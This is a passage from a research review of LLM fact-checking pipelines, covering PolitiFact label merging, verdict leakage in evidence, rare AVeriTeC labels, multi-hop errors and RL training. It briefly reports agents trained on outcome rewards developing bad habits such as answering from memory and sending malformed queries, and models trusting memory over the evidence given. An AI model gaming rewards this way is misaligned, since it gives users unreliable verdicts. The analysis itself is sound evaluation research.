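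A single misreading can also change the verdict. The evidence gives tuition "for a four-year public university" as $5,836, which a model could take as the price of the whole degree. The scholarships would then cost only $122.6 billion, and both halves of the claim would look true. Numbers are a common weak point. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports that the seven systems averaged 0.16 on numerical claims and between 0.25 and 0.36 on every other type.

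Researchers who reduce PolitiFact's scale to fewer labels don't agree on where the middle ratings belong. *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (Quelle and Bovet, 2023) uses two labels. *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) and *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) both use three, but with different boundaries.

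| Study | Mostly true becomes | Half true becomes | Mostly false becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* | true | true | false |
| Tang and colleagues | half-true | half-true | false |
| Glockner and colleagues | true | mixed | mixed |

Gravel's claim would therefore count as true in one study, half-true in another and mixed in the third. This makes scores on merged labels hard to compare, even when all the claims come from PolitiFact.

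### Claims that mislead by omission

Tang and colleagues define a half-truth more narrowly than PolitiFact does. Under their definition, a half-truth states only accurate facts but omits information that would make its implied message much less plausible. Gravel's statement doesn't fit this definition because one of its numbers is wrong.

In one example, HiSS labelled the claim "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher" true, because utility costs did rise during Barack Obama's presidency. The claim implies that his economic policies were to blame. But electricity rates had risen significantly faster under George W. Bush, and the trends under the two presidents were not radically different.

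RAV would probably make the same mistake, because its question agent is not allowed to introduce outside facts. This is an inference from its prompts, since Shukla and colleagues don't report RAV's scores for each label. The agent could ask whether utility bills were higher under Obama, and the answer would be "yes". Even if the evidence mentioned Bush, the agent could not ask about him, because his name would not be in the claim or the answer. The agent would stop once everything in the claim was confirmed, and the verdict agent would receive a single "yes".

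The rule allows some useful questions. The agent could ask how utility bills had changed before Obama took office without using any outside fact. An AVeriTeC claim that the United States had reduced greenhouse emissions "in previous years" is a similar case. The annotators first found that emissions fell from 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017. They then asked whether emissions rose after 2017, and found an estimated increase of 3.4% in 2018. They labeled the claim conflicting evidence/cherry-picking.

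RAV's rule would allow the question about the years after 2017, because that year appears in an earlier answer. But the first two answers already support the claim, so the agent would need some reason to continue. Its published instructions don't include looking for what a claim leaves out. The verdict prompt has a slot for the permitted labels but no explanation of how "half-true" differs from "mostly-true".

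### Adding a step that looks for omissions

Tang and colleagues built TRACER, which re-examines the verdict of another fact-checking system. It works in four stages:

1. A small classifier marks each evidence sentence as *presented* (the claim already conveys it) or *hidden*.
2. GPT-4o-mini, which they fine-tuned for this task, writes down the claim's implied message.
3. A model lists the assumptions behind that message and considers, for each one, whether the message would still hold if the assumption were false. If it would not, the system looks for hidden sentences that support or contradict the assumption.
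4. A model reads the original verdict, the implied message, the assumptions and the sentences found, and keeps or changes the label.

The utility-bill claim implies that Obama's policies were to blame, which assumes something like bills rising faster under him than before. The hidden sentences about Bush contradict this assumption, and TRACER changed the label from true to half-true.

The test set had 2,000 PolitiFact claims from 2020 to 2025, of which 1,501 were false, 406 half-true and 93 true. Most systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, but HiSS ran on the older GPT-3.5-turbo because it did better with that model. The first three columns of the table cover only the half-true label, and all figures are percentages.

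| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramFC | 18.2 | 6.9 | 10.0 | 56.9 |
| QACheck | 24.3 | 54.4 | 33.6 | 48.8 |
| HiSS | 53.7 | 37.9 | 44.4 | 78.3 |
| One call with written reasoning | 45.0 | 63.8 | 52.8 | 76.3 |
| HiSS with TRACER | 55.3 | 66.8 | 60.5 | 81.9 |
| One call with TRACER | 48.5 | 79.3 | 60.2 | 78.5 |

Calling every claim half-true would give an F1 of 33.7 on that label, so QACheck was no better than a constant answer. ProgramFC found only 7% of the half-true claims, as expected from a method built around a true-or-false expression. The single call had a higher half-true F1 than all three question-based systems. Splitting a claim into the facts it states therefore doesn't seem to help with omission, although the comparison with HiSS is uncertain because the models differ.

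TRACER raised the half-true F1 of HiSS by 16 points and that of the single call by 7. Overall accuracy rose less, but it is a weak measure here because always answering "false" would be 75% accurate. Tang and colleagues added TRACER's stages to HiSS one at a time to see which helped most. Writing down the implied message raised half-true F1 from 44.4 to 50.9, and listing the assumptions raised it to 61.2. Testing whether each assumption mattered lowered it slightly, to 60.5, but raised macro-F1 from 61.7 to 65.7 by removing false alarms.

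These gains may be larger than a system would achieve on new claims, because the evidence came from PolitiFact's own articles. Tang and colleagues removed the paragraphs that justify the rating, but a sentence comparing Bush with Obama is in the article only because a journalist had already noticed the omission. A system that searched for its own evidence would first have to think of the comparison.

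### Evidence that already contains the verdict

Using a fact-checker's article as evidence creates a broader problem with leakage. Glockner and colleagues set two conditions for a realistic test. The evidence must be *sufficient* to justify the verdict and *unleaked*, meaning that it contains no information that became available only after someone had checked the claim. Of the 16 datasets they surveyed, six contained no real misinformation, and none of the other ten met both conditions.

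They then measured leakage in MultiFC, a large collection of claims from fact-checking sites with evidence from Google. Of its 16,244 false or misleading claims, 69.7% had at least one search result that came from a fact-checking site or contained a telltale phrase such as "hoax". When they read the evidence for 100 of the remaining claims, they found leaks for 32.

To see whether this affects scores, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the same dataset. Its macro-F1 on PolitiFact claims was 0.60 with leaked evidence and 0.26 without. Including the claim barely improved the model's score across all the PolitiFact test claims, which was 0.53 with the claim and the search results and 0.52 with the search results alone.

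For Politi-Fact-Only, three annotators tried to remove such leaks from articles about 3,000 PolitiFact claims, 600 for each of five labels. They edited the articles by hand, taking 20 to 25 minutes per claim. They removed the final ruling, any sentence that contained or defined a label or gave the verdict away, and any conclusion that only repeated earlier material. In an article about a photo said to show a crash in Eminence, Indiana, for example, they deleted the comment that people were "mischaracterizing" an old picture but kept the fact that a photographer took the picture in Fort Worth, Texas, in 2021.

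After the editing, Shukla and colleagues dropped eighteen claims that no longer had enough evidence, which left 2,982. The articles became 18% shorter on average. Articles about false claims lost 25% of their length and those about true claims lost 10%, apparently because fact-checkers give more explicit verdicts when they reject a claim.

The table shows macro-F1 before and after the cleaning. For the three smaller models, the direct and RAV rows again use different versions of each model (base and instruction-tuned).

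| Method and model | Original articles | Cleaned articles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS, Llama-3.1-70B | 0.605 | 0.226 | −63% |
| Direct, Llama-3.1-70B | 0.572 | 0.316 | −45% |
| RAV, Llama-3.1-70B | 0.450 | 0.416 | −8% |
| RAV, phi-4 | 0.424 | 0.370 | −13% |
| Direct, Gemma-2-9B | 0.59 | 0.20 | −66% |
| RAV, Gemma-2-9B | 0.239 | 0.164 | −31% |
| Direct, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.21 | −56% |
| RAV, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.328 | 0.268 | −18% |
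| Direct, Mistral-7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | −30% |
| RAV, Mistral-7B | 0.366 | 0.272 | −26% |

Random guessing among five equally common labels would score about 0.20. HiSS fell from the best score in the table to little better than that, which suggests that most of its original score came from reading the fact-checker's conclusions. RAV lost less than direct classification with every model on which Shukla and colleagues tested both. But the 8% loss is for the largest model only, and it would be 16% using the other score the paper gives for that model, 0.377.

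Even the cleaned scores are probably too high. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that they could not remove every cue without losing necessary context, and their examples still contain several. In the cleaned article about a mostly-true statement by Senator John McCain, he still overstates a problem "but not by much" and stands on "pretty solid ground". The article about Gravel still contains the fact-checker's sums and compares them with estimates of the war's cost. Sentence-by-sentence editing also can't undo the journalist's choice of which facts to include.

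### When no evidence contradicts the claim

Without a published fact-check, there may be no evidence that directly refutes a false claim. Glockner and colleagues give the example of a claim that half a million sharks could die to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Nobody had written that vaccine production would not kill sharks. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to the false premise that the vaccines contained squalene, an oil from sharks' livers.

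Glockner and colleagues read how PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 100 false or misleading claims and set aside 25 that needed other skills, such as analysing an image. The remaining 75 divided as follows:

| How the fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Showed that the reasoning or source behind it did not support it | 35 |
| Found evidence that contradicted it directly | 20 |
| Traced it to an unreliable source, such as satire | 14 |
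| Found no trustworthy evidence for it | 5 |
| Relied on expert statements alone | 1 |

In 49 of the 75 cases, the fact-checkers had to know where the claim came from. A claim's wording doesn't always show that its source matters. Fact-checkers rejected the claim that 90% of rural women in Morocco are illiterate because it relied on a decade-old document from the US aid agency. The wording suggests checking official statistics, but no comparable statistics existed.

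A loop that only generates questions about whether each stated fact is true will find neither support nor contradiction for many political claims. It would also need questions about what the speaker based the claim on, and knowing the speaker and the date would help. Politi-Fact-Only records both, but RAV's question prompt has slots only for the claim and the history. InFact's first stage supplies some of this context by adding the author and date to the claim.

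### Chatbots and the six-point scale

Many people now check political claims by asking a chatbot directly. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 claims from PolitiFact's archive. The models chose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or answered that they did not have enough information. The table gives macro-F1 over the six ratings for some of these models, all from 2024 or early 2025.

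| Model | Claim alone | With web search | With summaries of PolitiFact articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | not tested | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.14 | not tested | 0.38 |

Given only the claim, GPT-4o chose the right rating for 27% of claims and DeepSeek-V3 for 26%, while always answering "false" would have been right for 31%. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, were only slightly better. Three of the four had a higher macro-F1 than the standard model from the same company, by 0.06 on average, and the fourth scored 0.03 lower. OpenAI's o1 had the highest macro-F1 of the reasoning models, at 0.38.

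Web search greatly improved the two OpenAI models and slightly worsened Google's. The Gemini models almost never cited a web page, which may explain why they didn't improve. GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim in 46% of its answers, so its score of 0.76 depends partly on finding a published verdict, which doesn't exist for claims that nobody has checked yet.

The OpenAI models mostly cited reliable sources with left-leaning audiences. DeVerna and colleagues measured a site's political leaning by which Twitter users shared links to it, not by what it published. PolitiFact was the most cited source, and the lean remained when they left it out. They suggest the lean could come from the models, the search engines or a correlation between accuracy and political leaning among news sources. Whatever its cause, the lean could reduce trust in the verdicts.

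The models scored highest when given GPT-3.5's summaries of PolitiFact articles. Each prompt contained the three, six or nine summaries closest to the claim (the table uses six), and the summary about the claim itself was among the closest six 98% of the time. Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets, so a model could score well by finding the matching summary and copying the verdict.

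DeVerna and colleagues conclude that lack of access to the right information limits models more than poor reasoning does. Their experiment can't establish this, because every summary they tested included the verdict. The result still shows that a database of past fact-checks works well for claims that politicians repeat, at least with larger models. The small Llama model reached only 0.38 even when given the verdict.

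Newer models would probably do better, but the 2026 evidence is thin. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) includes a check of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, against PolitiFact verdicts. The model rated 2,159 claims from 0 to 1 for how misleading they were. Its average rating rose from 0.37 for true claims to 0.55 for mostly true, 0.77 for mostly false and 0.90 for false.

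Individual verdicts were less reliable. With the ratings reduced to two labels, macro-F1 was 0.70 to 0.73, depending on the cut-off. The model correctly classified more than 90% of the false and mostly false claims but only 52% to 66% of the true and mostly true ones. The test also left out half-true claims, the hardest label. Quelle and Bovet had found a similar pattern with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 three years earlier. Both models were right on over 90% of pants-on-fire claims, did worse on true statements than on false ones, and struggled with half-true and mostly-false claims.

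### The rare labels in AVeriTeC

AVeriTeC's labels for conflicting evidence and not enough information raise similar difficulties, and each covers only a small share of the claims. When Malon let GPT-4o choose among all four labels, its accuracy on 200 development claims was 41.5%, with an F1 of 0.15 for not enough information and 0.07 for conflicting evidence. When GPT-4o could return only "supported" or "refuted", accuracy rose to 75.0%.

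The two rare labels make up 14.6% of the development set, so Malon accepted getting those claims wrong to do better on the rest. The 33.5-point gain is much larger than that share, so GPT-4o had been giving the rare labels to many claims that were supported or refuted. The choice made sense in a contest, but a reader would get "supported" or "refuted" for every cherry-picked claim.

Most of the top systems in the 2024 contest also did much worse on the rare labels than on the common ones, according to the organisers' report, *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024). In the 2025 contest, with open models of up to 32 billion parameters, no system scored above 0.1 on either rare label. The averages were 0.28 for refuted claims, 0.22 for supported ones, 0.03 for not enough information and 0.02 for conflicting evidence. These scores count a verdict only if the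 system also found adequate evidence, so the systems may have chosen the right label more often than the scores suggest.

Four of the seven teams scored zero on both rare labels, "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence". One of the four, EFC, assigned these labels by measuring how similar the retrieved text was to the claim, without asking a language model. Of the 1,000 test claims, only about 42 lacked enough evidence and 17 had conflicting evidence. The best score on conflicting evidence, 0.06, corresponds to one correctly labelled claim. A system that leans towards "refuted" does well on this test, because 72% of the claims have that label.

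Akhtar and colleagues also had people read some of the evidence the systems retrieved and choose a verdict based on it. Each row of the table shows how the systems labeled claims with a particular human verdict, in percent.

| Human verdict on the same evidence | System: supported | System: refuted | System: not enough | System: conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 80 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Refuted | 13 | 77 | 6 | 4 |
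| Not enough information | 30 | 41 | 24 | 5 |
| Conflicting | 24 | 65 | 6 | 6 |

When people thought the evidence conflicted, the systems agreed only 6% of the time and usually returned "refuted". Better retrieval alone would not have fixed these errors, because people could already see the conflict in the evidence. The percentages suggest that there were only 17 such samples, though, so the exact figures mean little.

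### How far do people agree?

A system can't be expected to match PolitiFact every time if people reading the same evidence choose different ratings. Shukla and colleagues had three annotators and one PolitiFact annotator label 200 claims, and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

The annotators' agreement score, corrected for chance, was 0.709. If they used the five labels about equally often, two annotators would agree on about 20% of claims by chance, and a score of 0.709 would correspond to agreement on about 77%.

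RAV's macro-F1 of 0.416 is far below this level. The two measures differ, but they are close enough for a rough comparison when the labels are equally common, and the gap is too large for human disagreement to explain. The human figure may also be too high. If the three annotators were the people who had cleaned the articles, they may already have seen PolitiFact's rulings.

The kappa covers all five labels together, so it doesn't show how often people confuse half-true with mostly-true or mostly-false. Other evidence suggests that the judgement is hard. Annotators for the 2025 AVeriTeC test set had to choose the right verdict for just over half of the training claims to qualify. Glockner and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Nieminen and Sankari judged that 11% of the claims PolitiFact had rated were uncheckable.

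### What wrong verdicts do to readers

Errors matter more if readers believe them. In 2024, DeVerna and the same three colleagues published an experiment on this in *PNAS*, titled *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. Discernment is the ability to tell accurate headlines from inaccurate ones. DeVerna and colleagues summarise the finding in their later paper, writing that inaccurate or poorly justified fact-checks can make people worse at judging news headlines.

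A checker that leans towards "false" is particularly risky for political claims because it will make many of its mistakes on true statements. At the rates measured for GPT-5.4 mini, it would label as misleading between a third and a half of the claims that PolitiFact rated true or mostly true.

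## Where do these pipelines fail on encyclopaedic claims?

Claims written from Wikipedia avoid most of the problems that political claims cause. The source is fixed, nobody wrote the claims to persuade voters, and the labels have no degrees of truth. Aly and colleagues told the FEVEROUS claim writers to avoid opinions, figures of speech and contemporary politics, and they acknowledge that the dataset ignores cherry-picking. Given gold evidence, people labelled 90% of a sample of HoVer claims correctly, and Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, scored 0.90 on FEVEROUS in a single call.

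Connecting the facts remains difficult. FEVEROUS annotators recorded the main challenge of each claim, such as combining several pages, distinguishing things with the same name, combining tables with text, or doing arithmetic. The number of questions RAV asks per claim gives a rough idea of how hard each type is. The average ranged from four for two-hop HoVer claims to eight for FEVEROUS claims that combine tables with text. FEVEROUS claims whose main challenge was neither tables nor arithmetic took five or six. Some of these questions are failed attempts, so the counts reflect how difficult a claim was for RAV to check as well as the claim's complexity.

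### Following names from page to page

HoVer's longer claims hide names behind descriptions. In one four-hop claim, the model of car that Trevor Bayne drives came out for model year 2006, and the 1997 rookie of the year in the CART racing series drives it in NASCAR's Sprint Cup. A question loop could check this in four steps:

1. Which car does Trevor Bayne drive? The Ford Fusion.
2. Did the Ford Fusion come out for model year 2006? Yes.
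3. Who was CART's rookie of the year in 1997? Patrick Carpentier.
4. Did Patrick Carpentier drive a Ford Fusion in the Sprint Cup? Yes.

If the first answer is "Ford Mustang" instead, the second and fourth questions are about the wrong car. A system that searches all of Wikipedia would find pages about the Mustang and answer "no" to both. With gold evidence, which doesn't mention the Mustang, the answer agent would probably reply that it can't answer. Either way, the system is likely to refute the claim. The error is hard to spot in the log because the later answers are right for the questions asked.

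A correct name can also lead to the wrong page. Ford sold an unrelated car called the Fusion in Europe from 2002, and a search that returned its page would also refute the claim. *Verify-in-the-Graph* (2025) builds a graph of the things a claim mentions, partly to resolve such ambiguities. Pronouns can be ambiguous too. *ClaimPKG* (2025) notes that three- and four-hop claims often run over several sentences, so the system has to work out what a word such as "it" refers to.

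The hidden names also make the evidence harder to find. Jiang and colleagues ran a keyword search with the whole claim and kept the 100 closest pages. These included every page needed for 80% of the supported two-hop claims, 39% of the three-hop claims and 16% of the four-hop claims.

As a safeguard, Pavlíček and colleagues' dependency controller checks each answer against a quotation from the source. This can catch an invented answer, but not one supported by a genuine quotation about the wrong Fusion. The controller's formatting errors make it hard to tell whether the check itself helps.

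Another approach is to ask for one link at a time. *AgentGrad* (2026) describes a method for improving prompts automatically and applies it to GPT-5 mini, a small 2025 OpenAI model, searching for HoVer evidence. The original prompt for the second search was one line asking for a query. Under the improved version, the model must identify the one missing fact, choose a single linking entity, preferably a name from the summary of the first results, and never combine several requests. Shukla and colleagues had written much the same rule by hand for RAV's question agent.

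### How ProgramFC's plans go wrong

ProgramFC writes its whole plan before it has any answers, so its verdict can be wrong even if every answer is right. Pan and colleagues took 100 wrong verdicts for each length of HoVer claim and sorted them by cause. The models date from 2021 and 2022.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing name or variable | 8% | 20% | 18% |
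| Wrong program structure | 19% | 13% | 57% |
| Wrong function called | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| Sound program, but a step returned a wrong result | 71% | 62% | 23% |

Structural errors were by far the most common type of error on four-hop claims. One of these claims was that the ghost town of Emery is near a city close to the Ohio Turnpike. The program should have found the city near the Turnpike and checked whether Emery is near it. Instead it asked which city is near Emery and which city is near the Turnpike, then checked whether the two cities are near each other. If both answers were the same city, the program would be checking whether that city is near itself.

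Pan and colleagues did not classify the FEVEROUS errors, but their scores suggest that finding the evidence was the main problem. ProgramFC's macro-F1 fell from 0.927 with gold evidence to 0.681 when it had to search Wikipedia. On HoVer the drop was only 0.05 to 0.09. Part of the difference may be because the FEVEROUS search covered full articles, a larger collection than the introductions searched for HoVer. *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate* (2026) reran ProgramFC with its own search settings and base model and reported a FEVEROUS score of 0.656.

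### Tables and arithmetic

About 60% of the evidence sets in FEVEROUS include table cells. Some claims need many cells. For example, to check that a country won the most gold medals, a system has to read the whole gold medal column. Aly and colleagues' baseline, a small 2021 model, found only 69% of the relevant cells even when given the right table.

Much of the later work leaves out claims that need evidence from tables. Pan and colleagues kept only the 2,962 development claims that need only sentences as evidence. *Verify-in-the-Graph* applied the same filter, and *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate* used a simplified subset. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well these pipelines handle tables, the feature that sets FEVEROUS apart.

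This may also affect the comparison between RAV, which scored 0.906 on FEVEROUS, and ProgramFC, which scored 0.927. Shukla and colleagues report how many questions RAV asked about claims that combine tables with text, so their test set apparently included such claims. If so, the two scores come from different sets of claims.

### Three claims that RAV got wrong

Shukla and colleagues show one failed run for each of RAV's three agents. In every run, RAV returned "refutes" for a claim that the dataset labels as supported.

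They attribute the error on the claim about George Brown, the unofficial leader of Canada's Liberals, to the question agent. Its second question asked whether he began his leadership on 1 July 1867 but left out that the leadership was unofficial. As a result, the fact that the party had no official leader until 1873 could count against the claim. The evidence also describes Brown as the party's "elder statesman", whom leading Liberals regularly consulted, but no question elicited this.

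The answer agent probably contributed to the error too. It answered "no" to the second question, but the printed evidence mentions the 1867 election and not 1 July, so the right reply was that the text doesn't settle it. The date may come from a table cell that the paper doesn't print.

A better question would have kept the qualifier: "Did George Brown lead the Liberals in 1867 without officially holding the title?" Hu and colleagues found that accuracy on long chatbot answers rose when a model reviewed its own sub-claims, which supports checking for this kind of loss. Letting the question agent read the evidence looks less promising, because the RAV variant that apparently did so scored lower on FEVEROUS.

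For the claim about the video-game player BurNIng, they blame the answer agent. When asked about his 19 awards, it replied that the text doesn't specify how many he "personally" won, although neither the claim nor the question contains that word. The question agent then copied "personally" into its next question, making it narrower than the claim.

The answer agent could have reported the two yearly totals in the evidence as "10 championships in 2010 and 9 in 2011", which fits the ten-word limit, and left the addition to the verdict agent. It is the only RAV agent without worked examples, and adding some might teach it to do this. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) found that nine worked examples improved 11 of the 12 language models they tested. This support is indirect, because those models judged whole statements in one call.

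One claim says that Ghassan Muhsen has had "about 50" shows. Shukla and colleagues blame the verdict agent for the error, because it treated "over 48" as too low. The evidence lists over 18 solo exhibitions and over 30 joint shows. Read literally, that means at least 19 plus at least 31, or at least 50, but the answer agent had dropped the "over" from the solo count.

The verdict agent's published prompt has no instruction on approximate wording. Adding one might have prevented this, but nobody seems to have tested that in RAV. Seo and colleagues put cases of approximate wording in a separate category, where the verdict depends on how much rounding a reader allows. In their example, a document gives 1,000.3 where the statement has 1,000. About a tenth of the ambiguous cases they found were of this kind.

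### How "can't answer" becomes "refuted"

In the BurNIng run, the verdict agent wrote in its reasoning that it lacked the information to confirm or refute the number of awards. But it had only two labels, "supports" and "refutes", and it chose "refutes".

When a test uses two labels and gold evidence, researchers have dropped the claims that the evidence can't settle, so the evidence for every remaining claim should contain the answer. A failure to answer is therefore a sign that a question was badly worded or that the answer agent missed a passage. A system could reword the question and try again, but RAV may instead count the failure against the claim.

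Most of the resulting errors fall on true claims, as with ProgramFC's "and" rule. If the answer agent has an independent 5% chance of failing on each question, about 23% of true claims that take five questions would have at least one unanswered question, and the verdict agent might refute them all.

HoVer is different because its second label, "not supported", includes claims that the evidence leaves open. If the evidence doesn't address a claim, "can't answer" should lead to that label. But later papers often blur the distinction between "not supported" and "refuted". *ClaimPKG* lists HoVer's 2,000 "not supported" development claims under "refute". *ReflectFact* (2026), a multi-agent method that runs on GPT-4o-mini, removes the "not enough information" claims from a second dataset to make it consistent with HoVer. A reader who sees "refuted" for a HoVer claim therefore can't tell whether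 the evidence contradicts the claim or doesn't address it.

A third label, "not enough information", would probably have changed only the BurNIng verdict, because the logs for Brown and Muhsen contain a definite "no". The new verdict would still have been an error, since the dataset labels the BurNIng claim as supported, but a reader would have known to check it again.

A third label also works only if the model can recognise incomplete evidence. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained copies of DeBERTa, a small classifier, on scientific claims, varying only the kind of "not enough information" examples each copy learned from. They then tested the copies on 54 claims whose evidence was related but inconclusive, so the right label was always "not enough information".

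| Evidence in the "not enough information" training examples | Labelled correctly | Labelled supported | Labelled refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages that share many words with the claim | 69% | 14% | 17% |
| Irrelevant sentences from the cited paper | 68% | 7% | 25% |
| Passages on unrelated subjects | 22% | 57% | 21% |
| Irrelevant sentences from a predictable position | 0% | 91% | 9% |

A copy trained on examples with a fixed "no evidence" marker also got none of the 54 right, although it got every new example with the same marker right. It had learned to recognise the marker instead of judging the evidence. This matters for multi-hop claims, because a search that finds three of the four pages returns closely related but incomplete evidence. A classifier with poor training examples would tend to call such a claim supported, the opposite of RAV's error.

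Better training examples can help models recognise when evidence is insufficient. Aly and colleagues created more "not enough information" examples for FEVEROUS by removing a sentence or a table from complete evidence, and their baseline's F1 on that label rose from 0.09 to 0.34. Training may not always be necessary, though. Qiu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 language model, handled the hard cases well from instructions alone and became much worse after training on the fixed marker. Models with a third label can still misjudge when to use it. Pavlíček and colleagues' small model often abstained when it had complete evidence and, after searching all of Wikipedia, often returned a definite verdict when it should have abstained.

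### Answering from memory

Language models learn many of these facts from Wikipedia during training. The table compares RAV's macro-F1 with the scores of two older systems, all without evidence.

| System | HoVer, two hops | HoVer, three hops | HoVer, four hops | FEVEROUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022), one call | 0.565 | 0.518 | 0.497 | 0.601 |
| ProgramFC | 0.543 | 0.542 | 0.529 | 0.597 |
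| RAV with Llama-3.1-70B (2024) | 0.647 | 0.611 | 0.590 | 0.629 |

Guessing would score about 0.50 on HoVer, so the older systems had memorised little that helped. Llama scored higher, and current models have probably memorised more.

But a model's score without evidence doesn't measure memory alone. Jiang and colleagues' small classifier, which also saw no evidence, labelled 68% of three-hop claims and 64% of four-hop claims correctly, higher than Llama's scores on both types. They attribute this to clues in the wording. FEVEROUS has fewer such clues, and a similar classifier scored 58% there, compared with 56% for always choosing the most common label.

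A model's memory can also conflict with the evidence. HoVer's evidence comes from Wikipedia as it stood in October 2017, and FEVEROUS uses a copy from December 2020. The Muhsen claim describes him as "currently serving" as ambassador to Bahrain, which the evidence supports. A model that remembered a later version of the page might refute the claim, and the log would show only a short "no" with no sign of where it came from. Vladika and colleagues saw a model rely on its memory over the evidence when checking medical claims.

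A system could separately measure what the model remembers. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) introduces INTRA, a method that reads the model's internal activations as it processes a claim. Simple classifiers use the middle layers to estimate whether the claim is true, and INTRA combines their estimates into one score. Across nine datasets and three models, methods that read internal activations generally did better than methods based on the model's output probabilities. Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest using such scores alongside retrieval. In a pipeline like RAV, a disagreement between this score and the verdict could alert a reader, but it wouldn't stop remembered names from shaping the questions, as apparently happened with Monique Wittig.

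### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Some apparent errors are mistakes in the datasets. Seo and colleagues looked for these in 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including 300 from HoVer. Four language models judged each example. When a model's verdict differed from the dataset's label, three further model judges examined its reasoning. People then reviewed the 344 examples where the reasoning passed all three judges.

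The dataset's label was wrong in 117 of these cases (6.7% of all examples). Another 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous, and the model was clearly wrong in only 68. The true number of bad labels could be higher, because nobody reviewed examples on which the models agreed with the dataset. Of the 300 HoVer claims, 19 were ambiguous.

Most of the corrections affected claims labelled as unsupported. After Seo and colleagues corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous examples, the number of unsupported claims across all the datasets fell from about 870 to 693, while the number of supported claims rose from about 870 to 897. In HoVer, unsupported claims fell from 150 to 133 and supported ones from 150 to 148. A system that returns "supported" for a claim labelled "not supported" may therefore be right more often than its score indicates.

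Correcting the labels also changed how the models ranked. The small verifier MiniCheck had a slightly higher macro-F1 than o1, a 2024 reasoning model from OpenAI, before the corrections (73.4 against 72.7), but a lower one afterwards (81.2 against 85.4). RAV's lead over ProgramFC on HoVer is only 0.01 to 0.03, small enough that faulty labels could account for it.

One of Jiang and colleagues' own examples seems to have a doubtful label. The claim is that Patrick Carpentier "currently drives" a Ford Fusion in the Sprint Cup, but according to the evidence he "competed" there, so a careful verdict agent could reasonably reject it. They automatically labelled two-hop claims of this kind as supported once other workers had confirmed that they matched the original question and answer.

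FEVEROUS annotators disagreed mainly about which evidence to use. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.65 overall but 0.92 when they had selected the same evidence. In a third of the disagreements between two annotators, one had chosen "not enough information". In the rest, one had chosen "supported" and the other "refuted". Aly and colleagues traced these to miscounted table cells, overlooked details in long claims, relevant pages that were hard to find, and simple slips. If a miscount remains in the dataset, a system that counts the cells correctly is marked wrong.

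## Can the whole procedure be trained instead of prompted?

Most of the systems described so far rely on prompts, which developers adjust after checking each stage's output. Sensible questions may still lead to searches that don't help the verdict, and developers won't notice this if they test the questions alone. The only signal that covers a whole run is whether the final verdict matches the dataset's label.

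Reinforcement learning can train a model on that signal by making outputs with above-average rewards more likely. The main systems below use a version called GRPO, which compares several runs on the same claim. Suppose a model makes eight runs, and two reach the right verdict. Those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct run gets an *advantage* of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ 1.7 and each wrong run gets about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of every word the model wrote in the correct runs and lowers the probability of those in the wrong runs.

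A pointless question therefore gets the same credit as a decisive one if the run happens to reach the right verdict. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) notes that rewards for the final outcome are often too sparse to guide long searches. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) describes bad habits that agents trained on such rewards can develop, such as answering from memory, repeating queries and sending empty or malformed ones.

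### ProFact: rewards for the intermediate steps

Some researchers train only one part of the procedure. Magomere and colleagues train the model that splits the claim, and *DeLIVeR* (2026) trains the question generator. In *From Verdict to Process*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) train one model, ProFact, to carry out the whole procedure. Like InFact, it writes all its questions, up to five, before searching. It then searches AVeriTeC's knowledge store for each question, answers from the three closest passages per search and gives the verdict. A run has at most 12 steps, which leaves room for only one search per question when there are five questions.

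The reward adds three parts, each between 0 and 1:

- **Questions:** how closely the questions match the annotators' questions, according to METEOR, a measure of word overlap.
- **Answers:** how closely the question-answer pairs match the annotators' pairs, on the same measure.
- **Verdict:** 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Yang, He and colleagues argue that these rewards help the model identify which stage caused a failure. But the training adds them into one total per run, and every word in the run still gets the same credit. The rewards can still separate two runs that reach the same verdict, one with good questions and one with poor ones. They also tried GiGPO, an algorithm that assigns credit more finely, but its AVeriTeC scores were 5 to 9 points lower. They suggest that GiGPO needs runs that pass through the same intermediate state, which is rare in fact-checking.

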